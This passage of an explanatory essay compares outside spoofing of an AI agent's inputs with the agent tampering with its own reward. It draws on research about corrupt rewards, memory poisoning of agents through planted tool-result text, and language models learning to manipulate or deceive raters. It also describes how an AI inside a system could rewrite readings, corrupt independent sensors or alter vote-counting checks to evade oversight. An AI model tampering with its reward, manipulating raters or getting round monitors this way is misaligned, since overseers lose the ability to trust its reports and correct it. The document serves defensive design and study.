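The general proof pairs worlds in the same way. Any world has a mirror world in which each true reward *R* becomes 1 − *R* and *C* is adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent sees the same readings in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both. Over *t* steps in the first world, let *M* be the highest possible total of true reward, *m* the lowest, and *G* the agent's total. Its regret there is *M* − *G*. In the mirror world it earns *t* − *G* and could have earned *t* − *m*, so its regret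 is *G* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one is half of that or more. *M* − *m* is the regret of the worst possible agent in the first world, so the theorem follows if we start from the world where it is largest.

The assumption behind this is extreme. If every corruption function is possible, the readings have no connection to the truth, as Everitt and colleagues point out. Their second negative result is more worrying because it holds even with very little corruption.

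This time, at most two states have false rewards, the agent can go to any state and stay there, and states with high rewards are common. An agent that maximises the observed reward can still do almost as badly as possible. So can an agent that maximises the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence, which makes its goal world-directed.

To see why, suppose there are ten states with true rewards between 0.1 and 1. The second agent visits them all and settles on the one it thinks is best, which has a reading of 1. In another possible world with the same readings, that state is worth 0.1, and the state with the lowest reading is worth 1. Only two readings are false, but the agent cannot tell this world from the first, so it settles on the same state and loses 0.9 per step for as long as it runs. With *n* states, the loss per step is 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.99 with a hundred.

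The theorem shows that this happens in some sets of possible worlds, assuming the agent has no other evidence. It doesn't show that world-directed agents usually fail. But a world-directed goal only gives an agent a reason to look for the truth, and the agent may still have no way to find it.

The damage can be smaller if the falsifier controls only a random fraction ε of the rewards. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) describes two worlds that produce identical readings under this restriction, though their true values differ by an amount proportional to √ε. If ε is 1%, √ε is 0.1. One reward in a hundred can shift an average that far because a rare reward may be large. For example, a false reward of 10 once every hundred steps adds 0.1 per step.

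### One piece of outside evidence

Everitt and colleagues' main remedy is to give the agent richer data, so that it can learn about a state's reward from sources other than that state. This assumes that the agent draws the right conclusion from the data. Nik Khah tested the assumption by giving language models the button game and one verified record, which showed a single round's actual reward next to the reward the scorekeeper had reported. The rules said that a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round, so one record was enough to settle whether the scorekeeper was lying.

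Qwen2.5-72B identified the lying scorekeeper every time. But it called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed and the record agreed with the report. It had understood the question, because it always answered correctly in the same situation when the prompt stated what had happened. Its error rate was also about 35 percentage points higher when the record concerned the sixth round instead of the fifth, though the round was irrelevant.

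The models were already old and had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning, so current agents may do much better. Still, the experiment shows that suspicion can do harm. A van that rejects its true coordinates is as lost as one that accepts false ones, and an outsider might find the first error easier to cause.

### The case for two

In a corrupt reward MDP, the corruption function is fixed before the agent acts. A real outsider can change the false readings in response to the agent's behaviour, and a real agent pursuing high readings can search for places where the readings are false.

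Suppose the van's receiver wrongly shows the delivery address at one parking space in a thousand. A van that chooses its spaces for other reasons gets a false reading about once in a thousand stops, but a van that seeks matching coordinates will park in the faulty space every time once it has found it. The √ε result offers no protection in the second case, because the van itself decides how often it receives a false reward.

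*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves an extreme version of this. If an agent maximises expected reward and rewiring its reward yields more per step than any genuine reward, it will rewire whenever it can, whatever it believes about the rest of the world. The assumption already contains much of this conclusion, because it excludes any task that yields as much reward as tampering. We could not prove a comparable theorem about what an outsider will do, because an outsider's choice does not depend on the agent's reward.

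In their 2021 article on tampering, Everitt and colleagues draw the line at this point. They contrast reward corruption, in which an agent gets unintended reward for any reason, with tampering, in which the agent itself has an improper influence on the reward process. The two threats then differ in several ways that matter to a defender:

| | Outside spoofing | Self-tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the falsehood? | Someone with aims of their own | The agent, sometimes out of a habit that training rewarded |
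| What does the chooser know? | Usually only part of the system | Often everything the agent needs for its work |
| What can the chooser reach? | Usually part of the observation channel | Possibly every reading after it arrives |
| Is the agent worse off by its own standard? | Usually, but this depends on its goal and on the falsehood | No, if it tampers to achieve its goal |
| Does the agent want to notice? | Yes, if it is worse off | It may already know, and has no reason to raise an alarm |
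| Does a more capable agent help the defender? | Usually, because it is better at spotting contradictions | No, because it can produce better falsehoods |

These are tendencies. An insider who attacks a system may know as much about it as the AI that runs it. An AI's greater capability can also help an outside attacker. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to store and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit through those memories.

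### Flattering and hostile falsehoods

Whether the agent is on the defender's side depends on its goal and on what the false reading shows. Call a falsehood *flattering* if it makes the agent appear more successful than it is, and *hostile* if it makes the agent appear less successful. For the delivery van, this gives four combinations:

| The van's goal | Flattering: it appears to be at the address but is on the motorway | Hostile: it appears to be on the motorway but is at the address |
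|---|---|---|
| Input-directed: matching coordinates | Has achieved its goal and has no reason to expose the attack | Loses points and wants a better reading, true or false |
| World-directed: being at the address | May be fooled, but wants to find out | May be fooled, but wants to find out |

The top left case is the worst for the defender. Suppose the van is 20 minutes from the address and earns one point for every minute its coordinates match the address. If it leaves the counterfeit signals alone, it earns the maximum of one point per minute. If it exposes them, it earns nothing for 20 minutes and then one point per minute. Exposing the signals can therefore only lower its score while they last.

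An outsider who knows the van's goal can therefore get it to cooperate. A thief who wants the parcel only has to supply the right coordinates, and the van will wait on the hard shoulder.

If the van expects the signals to stop, or expects the dispatcher to notice that no parcel has arrived and switch the van off, it might drive on to the address. It might also look for a way to keep the false reading, for example by triggering its own receiver fault before the thief's transmitter stops.

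The input-directed van can't be relied on to help stop hostile spoofing. It is losing points, which gives it a reason to investigate, but any matching coordinates would stop the loss, and tripping the receiver fault may be quicker than finding the transmitter. The attack also reduces the reward for honest work. By Ring and Orseau's calculation, an agent then needs less certainty that a delusion box exists before it tries to use one. Outside spoofing could thus push an agent into self-tampering that it would otherwise have avoided.

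The world-directed van has reason to correct false inputs in both cases, but a false reading that it has arrived may be harder for it to detect. A van that seems to have arrived stops driving and stops collecting evidence about where it is. If it seems to be on the motorway while its camera shows a front door, the contradiction is obvious.

A world-directed goal also gives the van a reason to protect only the readings it relies on. If the dispatcher would recall the van for taking a forbidden shortcut, the van could keep its own coordinates accurate but send the dispatcher false ones to improve its chance of reaching the address.

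### A convenient lie left alone

Some cases have features of both threats. Suppose an outsider's counterfeit signals show the van at the address, but its wheel counter shows that it is still 10 km away, and the van's AI detects the difference but does not report it.

This is still outside spoofing, because self-tampering requires an action that makes the inputs false, and the van has only kept quiet. If the van switches off the comparison with the wheel counter, or resets the counter to agree with the receiver, it has falsified an input itself. The dispatcher gets the same false position in every case, but a defence that relies on the van to raise the alarm already fails when the van keeps quiet.

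Silence can also be an honest mistake, so we need a way to tell whether the agent keeps quiet because the falsehood benefits it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) offers a test, using the example of a model that may have traded shares on inside information. Falsely denying the trade would protect the model's gains, while falsely confessing to it would bring no such advantage. A model that is merely inaccurate should make both errors, so one that favours false denials is probably responding to the benefit of misleading people.

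The same comparison would work for the van. Engineers could feed it flattering and hostile falsehoods that are equally easy to detect, and count how many of each it reports. Poor detection should affect both kinds, so if the van reports the hostile ones but not the flattering ones, its goal is the more likely explanation. The engineers would need to vary the wording and order of the tests, because Nik Khah's models favoured one verdict over another for reasons unrelated to any benefit.

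### Text that an agent writes into its own memory

Many AI agents keep a written memory because a language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. After each session, the memory system stores a summary, a list of facts or the whole record. Before the next session, it retrieves whatever seems relevant. An outsider who gets a false statement into one session can therefore influence many later ones.

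*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email which falsely states that the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without a memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the statement as a user preference might leak every invoice from then on, long after the email has left its context.

The tests used 155 series of tasks covering office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. The attacker could only add one piece of text to one tool result that the agent received. The table shows five memory systems, all used with GPT-5.6-Luna, on series in which every task came from the same area of work. The "refined" text is a version that another model repeatedly rewrote based on practice attacks.

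| Memory system | Series with a later success: original text | Series with a later success: refined text | Retrievals of the refined text that included later copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 63% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 37% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 46% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 52% |

The last column covers cases in which the agent retrieved entries that its memory system wrote or rewrote after the attack session. If an agent follows the planted instruction and stores a record of doing so, that record becomes new evidence for the instruction. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make the instruction look like an established practice.

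An agent may also ignore a message at first and obey it later. With Graphiti, the refined text succeeded immediately in 4% of the series and in at least one later session in 30%. With Mem0, the figures were 10% and 40%. Checking how an agent reacts when it first reads a suspicious message therefore misses much of the harm.

The attack was weaker when the memory already held around 50 ordinary conversations and the tasks came from different areas. Under those conditions, it had no later successes with Letta. With Memora, it still succeeded at least once in 45% of the series but affected only about 5% of later tasks.

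This is technically self-tampering, since the agent's own software writes the false entry. But the outsider chose the falsehood, and the agent gains nothing from it. An agent that understood what happened would have good reason to delete the entry. In these respects the agent is like a victim of outside spoofing, and its owner can expect its help.

The defender's technical problem, however, is closer to self-tampering. The false statement is in the agent's own words and comes from a store the agent is supposed to trust. A signature on each entry would confirm only that the agent's memory system wrote it, which is true of the false entry too. Dash and colleagues found that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover attacks on memory. A defence would at least need to record where each remembered statement first came from, and keep that record when the system summarises or merges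 entries.

### An agent that influences its raters

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings. The rater is then part of the observation channel, because their judgement turns facts about the AI's work into a score. An AI can raise the score by working better or by changing how the rater judges.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. An inspector who sampled a few conversations would probably have seen nothing wrong.

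The users were simulated and the models are now old, so these results show what training can produce, not how common it is. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) gives more recent figures, from conversations about public policy. An automated judge found manipulative cues, most often appeals to fear or guilt and attacks on other groups, in 30.3% of replies when the researchers explicitly steered the model towards manipulation, and in 8.8% when the steering was not explicit. These percentages measure how often manipulative language appeared, but not how often it worked or whether a model would use it to get better ratings.

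If an AI makes a rating false by telling the rater that a failed task succeeded, this is self-tampering, because the rating is an input to the AI's reward. To the rater, however, the AI is an outsider supplying false information, which the rater wants to detect. Defences that depend on a cooperative victim can therefore still work if they rely on the rater's cooperation rather than the AI's.

An AI that changes what the rater likes is harder to classify. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms alter their users' emotional state to get more "likes". A user in that state may sincerely like a post, so the "like" is a true report of the user's reaction. But if the algorithm's task is to provide useful content, the "like" is then worse evidence of usefulness, and Everitt and colleagues would count this as tampering. One practical test is whether the rater would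 keep the rating after learning how the AI obtained it.

### Ships that misreport their own position

People also falsify the readings that others use to monitor them. Shipping allows a close comparison of the two threats, because either can make a ship's position broadcasts false. Raymaker and colleagues call it *self-spoofing* when a ship broadcasts a false position while its own satellite receiver works correctly.

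Comparing a ship's track with those of neighbouring ships can distinguish self-tampering from outside spoofing, since a ship that falsifies its own reports is usually the only one in the area with an impossible track. The tanker *Hyperion*, which the United States, the European Union and Britain sanctioned in 2025 for carrying Russian oil, appeared several times at inland positions near Vladivostok. Other ships on the same route at the same time showed no similar errors.

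Raymaker and colleagues compared ships with impossible tracks against sanctions lists and found between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that had probably falsified their own positions. The lower figure counts only ships with a sustained period of impossible movement. The upper figure includes ships with even a single impossible report, and some of those reports may be glitches.

A sanctioned tanker could switch off its transponder, but the insurers and ports it needs treat silence as a warning sign. A false track keeps the broadcasts going while hiding where the ship loads or unloads. People in the harbour can see the ship, so the deception is aimed at distant regulators and commodity trackers who rely on the broadcasts.

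The practice of falsifying ship positions seems to be spreading. Lloyd's List Intelligence's *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* reports a marked rise in 2025 and names the Gulf of Oman as one centre. The i Paper's *The imitation game* (2026) describes more falsified positions north of Scotland and west of Ireland, as tankers avoid the English Channel. Neither gives counts that can be compared across years.

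The ship's officers resemble an AI whose own readings are separate from those that determine its score. They navigate by the true position and broadcast the false one, so the lie doesn't interfere with their work, and a check on the ship's receiver would find nothing wrong.

Comparing neighbours can also mislead, because an outsider who spoofed the signals of just one tanker would produce the same pattern as a tanker that falsified its own reports. Other vessels also use sanctioned ships' identity numbers, so a false track may belong to an impersonator. *SeaSpoofFinder* likewise warns that position broadcasts alone cannot show who was responsible. An investigator needs other evidence, such as a measurement of the radio signals or a sighting of the ship.

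### Households that slow their meters

A household pays less for electricity if its meter shows less consumption. Stay Energy Safe's *Helping you stay safe from energy crime* estimates that energy theft occurs in up to 1 in 150 British homes each year. Stay Energy Safe, an anonymous reporting service, received 13,796 reports in 2025, up 9% from 2024, though the increase may partly reflect greater awareness of the service. In a 2023 survey, 43% of electricians and gas engineers said that customers had asked them to tamper with a meter.

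The total stolen is uncertain because successful theft doesn't show up on the bill. RECCo, the company that administers Britain's retail energy code, commissioned an estimate that relied heavily on confirmed cases. The estimate was up to 2,837 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, and up to £1.4 billion for electricity and gas together at the prices of the time.

Britain uses anonymous tip-offs and penalties of up to five years in prison. These depend on people having neighbours who might report them and being afraid of prison. Technical countermeasures are easier to apply to machines. The Canadian utility BC Hydro introduced two of them together.

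BC Hydro's *Smart Metering & Infrastructure Program Business Case* (2011) describes new household meters that alert the company when somebody removes or manipulates them. The company also planned to install meters further up the line to measure how much electricity entered each area. If 100 units enter a street, the wires lose 5, and the household meters add up to 80, 15 units are missing.

An alarm inside the meter detects someone opening it, but not someone running a cable around it. Comparing the totals catches both, since the electricity is missing either way. But it identifies only the street, so the company still has to investigate to find the house.

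Before the programme, BC Hydro estimated its losses from theft at about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. By the end of 2015 it had installed 1.93 million household meters and expected to lose 175 gigawatt-hours or less in that financial year, a fall of about 80%. The loss figures are the company's own estimates, and they don't separate the effect of the alarms from that of the upstream meters.

India is building a similar but much larger system. Power Line's *Steady Gains* (2026) reports 54.67 million smart consumer meters installed, 1.42 million on local transformers and 164,981 on the main distribution lines. According to Lokmat Times, a government minister told parliament that data from all three levels together give a complete picture of where the energy goes.

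The upstream meter works even if the household is dishonest or uncooperative, because the household can change its own reading but not the company's. An AI in the grid's control centre might be able to change both readings after they arrive and make the totals agree.

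## Cross-checking many sensors

A meter further up the line can show that some household on a street has a false reading, but not which one. With enough overlapping sensors, an operator can sometimes work out the true state even though some readings are false. Control engineers call this *secure state estimation*. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) characterised how many corrupted sensors a system can withstand, and later researchers put the answer in a simple form.

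### The half-of-sensors limit

Suppose several thermometers measure the temperature of one room. They have no random error, but an attacker may control up to two of them and can make those show any temperature. The operator knows that at most two are false, but not which ones.

| Thermometers | Readings | Could it be 20°C? | Could it be 35°C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 20, 20, 20, 35, 35 | Yes, if the last two are false | No, because three would have to be false |
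| Four | 20, 20, 35, 35 | Yes, if the last two are false | Yes, if the first two are false |

With five thermometers, the operator can conclude that it is 20°C. With four, no calculation can determine the temperature, because an attacker could have produced these readings at either temperature. The attacker does have to make the two false readings match. If they were 35°C and 50°C, the operator could still conclude that it was 20°C, but the operator can't assume the attacker will make this mistake.

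The operator can still tell that something is wrong because the four readings disagree. One accurate thermometer is enough to cause a disagreement and expose an attack, but the operator needs an accurate majority to be sure of the temperature.

The general rule depends on whether a system is *observable*, meaning that its sensor readings over some period determine its state. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) proved in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* that an operator can always recover the state despite *k* corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2*k* sensors are removed. For example, one thermometer is enough to measure a room's temperature, so the room needs at least 2*k* + 1 thermometers for one to remain after 2*k* are removed.

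The proof is short. As in the power grid, write the readings as *Hx* + *f*, where *x* is the state and *f* is the injected error, which is zero for every accurate sensor. Suppose two different states, *x* and *x′*, could both explain the readings, each with at most *k* corrupted sensors. Then *Hx* + *f* = *Hx′* + *f′*, so

*H*(*x* − *x′*) = *f′* − *f*

The right-hand side is nonzero for at most 2*k* sensors. The other sensors would give the same readings in both states, so they could not determine the state by themselves. That contradicts the assumption if the system remains observable after losing any 2*k* sensors, so in such a system only one state fits the readings.

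Now suppose instead that all but 2*k* of the sensors give the same readings in *x* and *x′*. When the true state is *x*, an attacker can take over half of those 2*k* sensors and make them show what they would show in *x′*. The operator can't tell whether the state is *x* and these *k* sensors are false, or the state is *x′* and the remaining *k* are false.

If the attacker controls half or more of the sensors, removing 2*k* sensors leaves none. No method can then guarantee the right answer unless the operator has another reason to trust particular sensors.

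### When one sensor is not enough

Half is the best case, and the limit is lower in many systems because no single sensor determines the state. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) connects the problem to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the recipient can repair damaged symbols. Let *θ* be the largest number such that, no matter which *θ* sensors we remove, the rest still determine the state. The operator can detect up to *θ* corrupted sensors, but can correct for them only if there are fewer than (*θ* + 1)/2.

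The small grid with three meters has *θ* = 1, because any two of its meters determine the state but one alone does not. Its operator could therefore detect that one meter was false but not identify which one.

Five sensors may also be too few if two are false. Suppose the delivery van has five instruments, each of which narrows the van's position to a line on the map. Any two lines cross at one point, so any two accurate instruments determine the position. If an attacker controls two instruments, the other three lines still cross where the van is. But the attacker can pick a different point on one of those three lines and make both false lines cross there. Three lines then meet at each point, and the operator can't tell which is the van's position. A sixth, accurate instrument would break the tie because four lines would cross at the van's position.

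Adding sensors helps only if the attacker can't corrupt the new ones too. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) explains this by counting equations. Each extra sensor gives the operator one more equation, but also one more unknown, the error an attacker may have added to its reading. The operator always has more unknowns than equations, and can solve the problem only by assuming that most of the errors are zero.

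### Noise and a moving attacker

The theorem assumes that the operator has an accurate linear model of the system and knows an upper limit on the number of corrupted sensors. Mishra and colleagues note that an equivalent condition holds for nonlinear systems without noise. The theorem allows false readings of any size or pattern.

It also assumes that the attacker controls a fixed set of sensors, though the attacker may falsify different ones in that set at different times. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) describes this assumption as realistic when the system changes much faster than an attacker can take over a new sensor. The assumption suits an attacker who has to break into a guarded substation better than one who can switch between data streams in software.

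Random error makes a simple majority vote unreliable, because even accurate thermometers will show slightly different temperatures. To deal with this, Mishra and colleagues estimate the state separately from every group of *p* − *k* sensors, where *p* is the total number of sensors and *k* is the maximum number that could be false. They then look for a group whose readings have been consistent with its own estimate over a long period.

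The chosen group may still contain a false sensor, but only one whose errors do little damage. Over a long enough period, the average error is almost as low as the operator could achieve with the *p* − *k* accurate sensors left if the attacker took the most useful ones. No method can guarantee better, because the attacker could make the sensors it took output zero.

The number of groups grows quickly. With 15 sensors, five of them attacked, there are 3,003 groups to check. In simulations of that size, a smarter search found a consistent group about ten times faster than checking them one by one. However, Showkatbakhsh and colleagues point out that the general problem belongs to a class with no known fast solution.

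*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) applies the theory to monitors that supervise learned controllers. It finds that a small loss of accuracy in the estimated state can make the monitor's safety guarantee fail abruptly, even though the estimate may worsen only gradually as attacks increase.

### Cross-checks in airliners

Airliners can determine their position using satellite receivers, radio equipment that measures distance and direction to ground beacons, and an *inertial reference system*, which calculates the aircraft's movement from its acceleration and rotation. The inertial system needs no outside signal, so a spoofer cannot directly falsify its readings. But its small errors add up over time, so many aircraft use satellite positions to correct it.

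That correction makes the two sources less independent. Honeywell Aerospace's *Spoofing and jamming* explains that the company's older flight management systems chose position sources in a fixed order, starting with GPS. Newer versions choose the most accurate source available, so they are more likely to use a hybrid inertial unit that GPS constantly updates. If the GPS position is false, the inertial position may be false too.

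The problem can begin before take-off, when the crew gives the inertial system its starting position. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) warns that the system may automatically pick up a spoofed position then, and advises crews in spoofing areas to switch off the GPS receiver before aligning the system manually.

False data can also bypass a cross-check. In December 2023, the cargo airline UPS warned its pilots that spoofing could corrupt the altitude used by the terrain warning system. Switching off GPS updates to the flight management computer would not protect that system, and false alarms could occur at any time after the spoofing, according to AIN's *GNSS jamming and spoofing events present growing danger* (2024).

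*GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026) describes, from Boeing's point of view, how aircraft systems check satellite data. Some systems compare it with other sensors, but engineers designed these checks to catch failed signals, and nobody has measured how well they work against spoofing. Other systems do little or no checking, and many functions accept the satellite time and date without any comparison.

Boeing has installed software on 886 of its 777 and 787 aircraft to record these problems. Between June 2024 and May 2025, those aircraft made 305,510 flights and reported a GPS problem on about 30% of them. Most of the affected flights lost the signal, which jamming can cause. But 19% of the affected flights had position errors and 9% had time or date errors, which are more typical of spoofing. Receivers recovered before landing after 94% of signal losses, but after only 77% of time or date errors.

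Boeing is updating its receivers, terrain warnings and hybrid inertial systems, and reviewing how every system on board uses GPS. Boeing's *Recommended Best Practices in Case of GNSS Interference* (2025) describes one aim as turning spoofing into a denial of service with as little disruption as possible, meaning the aircraft would reject the false signals and continue as if it had lost GPS. Collins Aerospace's *Building Resilient GNSS Systems* (2024) describes a receiver that can accept software that detects a spoofer and then relies on inertial data for a while.

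These measures depend on other sources remaining accurate. Murphy expects aircraft to keep using ground beacons and inertial systems as backups, because satellite navigation can only be made so robust.

### Seeing a reward from somewhere else

In their 2017 theory of corrupt rewards, Everitt and colleagues propose a similar cross-check for an agent that learns from rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner gets evidence about a state's reward only while it is in that state. The household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower therefore gets all its evidence about the shower's reward while the sensor is faulty.

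With *decoupled* feedback, an agent in one state can also learn the reward of another. The robot could go to the kitchen and ask a person how valuable it is to stand in the shower. Everitt and colleagues assume that whether a reading is false depends on where the agent is, not on which state the reading describes. At most *q* states are corrupt, meaning the agent may get false readings while in them. The designers may also have made some states safe, such as the laboratory where they built the robot.

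Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every state's true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each reward from a safe state or from more than 2*q* states. A reading from a safe state is always true. Among more than 2*q* observations, at most *q* are false, so the majority must be right.

Their example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. At most one state is corrupt. The table shows what the agent might see, with the reward of state 1 first in each pair:

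| Type of feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, unknown) | (unknown, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, both views show rewards of (0, 1). Any other true rewards would require both states to be corrupt, so the agent can rule them out. With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), because only those rewards would require both states to be corrupt.

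The agent succeeds here only because the two views agree. The theorem doesn't guarantee success, because it requires more than 2*q* views and the agent has exactly 2*q*. If the agent saw (0, 1) from state 1 and (1, 0) from state 2, either view could be the false one. A third state from which it could see both rewards would break the tie.

Each state from which the agent can see a reward corresponds to one thermometer in the earlier problem, and the *q* corrupt states correspond to the *k* false thermometers. In both cases, the accurate readings must outnumber the false ones, so the total must be more than twice the maximum number of false readings. A safe state corresponds to a thermometer that the operator knows is accurate, so no vote is needed.

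Everitt and colleagues use the theorem to compare ways of teaching an agent what to value. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only if no reward is corrupt. An agent that learns by watching a person does somewhat better, but it usually gets evidence only about states the person can soon reach. Careful human evaluations in a safe laboratory could cover every state. Stories could too, since people can tell them in many places about any situation.

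### An agent that wants the false reading

The guarantee applies to an agent that tries to maximise true reward. Once such a robot learns that the shower is worthless, it stays out. A robot that maximises observed reward could learn the same fact and still go to the shower, because its reading is highest there.

Everitt and colleagues show this behaviour in a small grid without decoupled feedback. Several tiles had a true reward of 0.9, while a corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. A standard learning algorithm earned an average observed reward of 0.924 and a true reward of about 0.009. More evidence about the corrupt tile would not have helped, because the algorithm was designed to maximise observed reward and was already doing so.

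The designers could count the votes themselves and reward the agent according to the majority. The agent would then gain nothing by falsifying only a few readings. But it would have a reason to falsify more than half of them, or to change the program that counts the votes.

Whether it could do so depends on its abilities. Ballotta and colleagues justify the limit on corrupted sensors in secure state estimation by noting that sensors are often spread over a large area and attackers have limited resources. An outsider may need a new break-in for each additional sensor, whereas an agent that already handles all the readings may need only one more line of code. Everitt and colleagues expect agents to get better at exploiting corrupt rewards as they get better at earning reward. A value of *q* that was safe for one agent may therefore be too low for a more capable one.

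The agent can also defeat the vote by corrupting all its sources at once. Everitt and colleagues assume that most places are free of corruption, which is reasonable for a faulty sensor in a shower. The assumption fails for the fake diamond that moves with the agent's view, because the agent sees it from every place. In a grid with 100 states, all 100 are then corrupt (*q* = 100), and moving around adds no independent evidence.

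Cross-checking can also miss tampering with what the sensors measure. If somebody puts a heater next to all five thermometers, they will agree on a temperature that is wrong for the rest of the room. Five satellite receivers on one van will agree on a false position if they all receive the same counterfeit signals.

The number of sensors is therefore a misleading measure of safety. If one action can falsify three of five sensors, an attacker who can take only one action may still control the majority. A defender should instead work out how many sensors a single action could falsify, whether at the scene, in a shared power supply or in the computer that receives the data.

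### Independent of whom?

The answer depends on who might take that action. Here is how four additional sources of evidence about the van's position would respond to each threat:

| Additional source | Counterfeit satellite signals around the van | The van's AI rewriting data in its own computer |
|---|---|---|
| A second satellite receiver on the van | Also false | The AI can rewrite it |
| A wheel counter on the van | Still accurate, unless software corrects it from the satellite position | The AI can rewrite it |
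| A satellite tracker in the parcel that reports directly to the dispatcher | Also false | Out of the AI's reach |
| A camera at the address that reports directly to the dispatcher | Still accurate | Out of the AI's reach |

Independence between the sensors is the kind that helps against an outsider. The sensors should rely on different physical effects, get their data by different routes and not be used to correct one another, so that falsifying one doesn't falsify the rest. The wheel counter is independent of the satellite receiver in this way, but the parcel's tracker isn't.

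Cross-checking can catch tampering by the AI only if the sensors are independent of it. Using sensors that rely on different physical effects doesn't help if every reading passes through a computer the AI controls. The tracker uses the same satellites as the van, but it can still expose a false "arrived" message because its report goes straight to the dispatcher. The dispatcher also has to compare the two reports on a system the AI can't change.

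Even a separate reporting route doesn't stop the AI from changing what the sensors detect. It could park beside a device that rebroadcasts satellite signals, which would also fool the tracker, or put a picture in front of the camera. To withstand both outside spoofing and self-tampering, a set of sensors must still have an accurate majority, or at least one source known to be safe, after the worst that either an outsider or the AI could do.

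A separate sensor can also be a more attractive target. The van's AI doesn't navigate by the parcel's tracker, so it would lose nothing by corrupting the tracker if it could get access.

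## Defences that rely on a secret or a barrier

A vote among sensors fails once a falsifier can falsify most of their readings. Other defences can protect even a single sensor, as long as the falsifier lacks the key that signs a message, advance knowledge of a random test signal, or access to the measuring equipment. Outsiders often lack all three, but an AI that runs the system may have them from the start unless its overseer withholds them.

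### Signed satellite messages

A satellite receiver relies on both the data in each satellite's message and the time at which the signal arrives. Galileo, the European Union's navigation system, now lets civilian receivers check that the data are genuine. The service, *OSNMA* (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication), works in four steps:

1. Galileo uses a secret key to compute a short tag from a satellite's message, and broadcasts the message and the tag.
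2. Galileo reveals the key some time later.
3. The receiver checks that the key comes from Galileo.
4. The receiver computes the tag for itself and accepts the message if the two tags match.

The third step works because Galileo makes its keys in a chain. It computes each key from the one before with a function that is practically impossible to reverse, then reveals the keys in the opposite order. A receiver can apply the function to a new key and check that the result matches the previous key it received, but nobody can work out the next key in advance. An ordinary digital signature authenticates the first key revealed.

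A forger without the key would have to guess the tag. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) sets the minimum tag length at 40 bits, so a guess has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right. Once a key is public, anybody can make valid tags with it, so the receiver must reject messages that arrive too late. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, the receiver's clock must therefore be within 30 to 300 seconds of Galileo's, depending on the operating mode.

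OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that every truck or bus newly registered in the EU since December 2025 has needed a tachograph (a device that records driving time) with OSNMA on board. The service definition rules out uses that affect human safety unless a certified or otherwise legally approved system complements OSNMA. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) describes a Finnish paper which found that strong jamming can degrade the service.

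In *OSNMA*, Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy tested a prototype receiver before the launch. On a rooftop in Calgary, it could authenticate messages 99.87% of the time over 24 hours. Among the city's tall buildings, this fell below 79% because the receiver kept missing parts of the data. The team then tested the receiver in a field trial in Norway in September 2023, where the organisers broadcast several kinds of false signal. OSNMA raised an alert whenever the messages were synthetic. When the organisers rebroadcast genuine signals, the receiver reported the messages as authentic and computed a false position from them.

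Both results follow from the design, because the tag covers the message's contents but not its arrival time. An attacker doesn't even need a simple repeater. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* that attackers can keep the valid data and change the timing of the signal that carries it, so a careful carry-off is still possible.

Galileo's next service, the Signal Authentication Service (SAS), is meant to protect the timing. The satellites encrypt part of the signal that receivers use to measure distance, so an attacker can't generate it in advance. The receiver records a short piece of this signal and waits for the OSNMA key. It then uses the key and a downloaded file to work out what the piece should look like, and checks that it arrived when expected. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) reports that receivers in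 Norway and the Netherlands computed the first positions from these signals on 16 September 2026, using five satellites. EUSPA's *Beyond OSNMA* gives early 2027 as the planned start of the service.

Even SAS won't stop a plain repeater. *Assessment of a Low Power Offset BPSK Component for Spreading Code Authentication* explains that no check based on the satellite signal alone can detect one, because the repeated signal is the true signal. The remaining clue is the delay the repeater adds. Pirsiavash and colleagues say a receiver could notice a delay of more than a few milliseconds if it has tracked the satellites continuously or has another source of time.

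### When the AI controls the receiver

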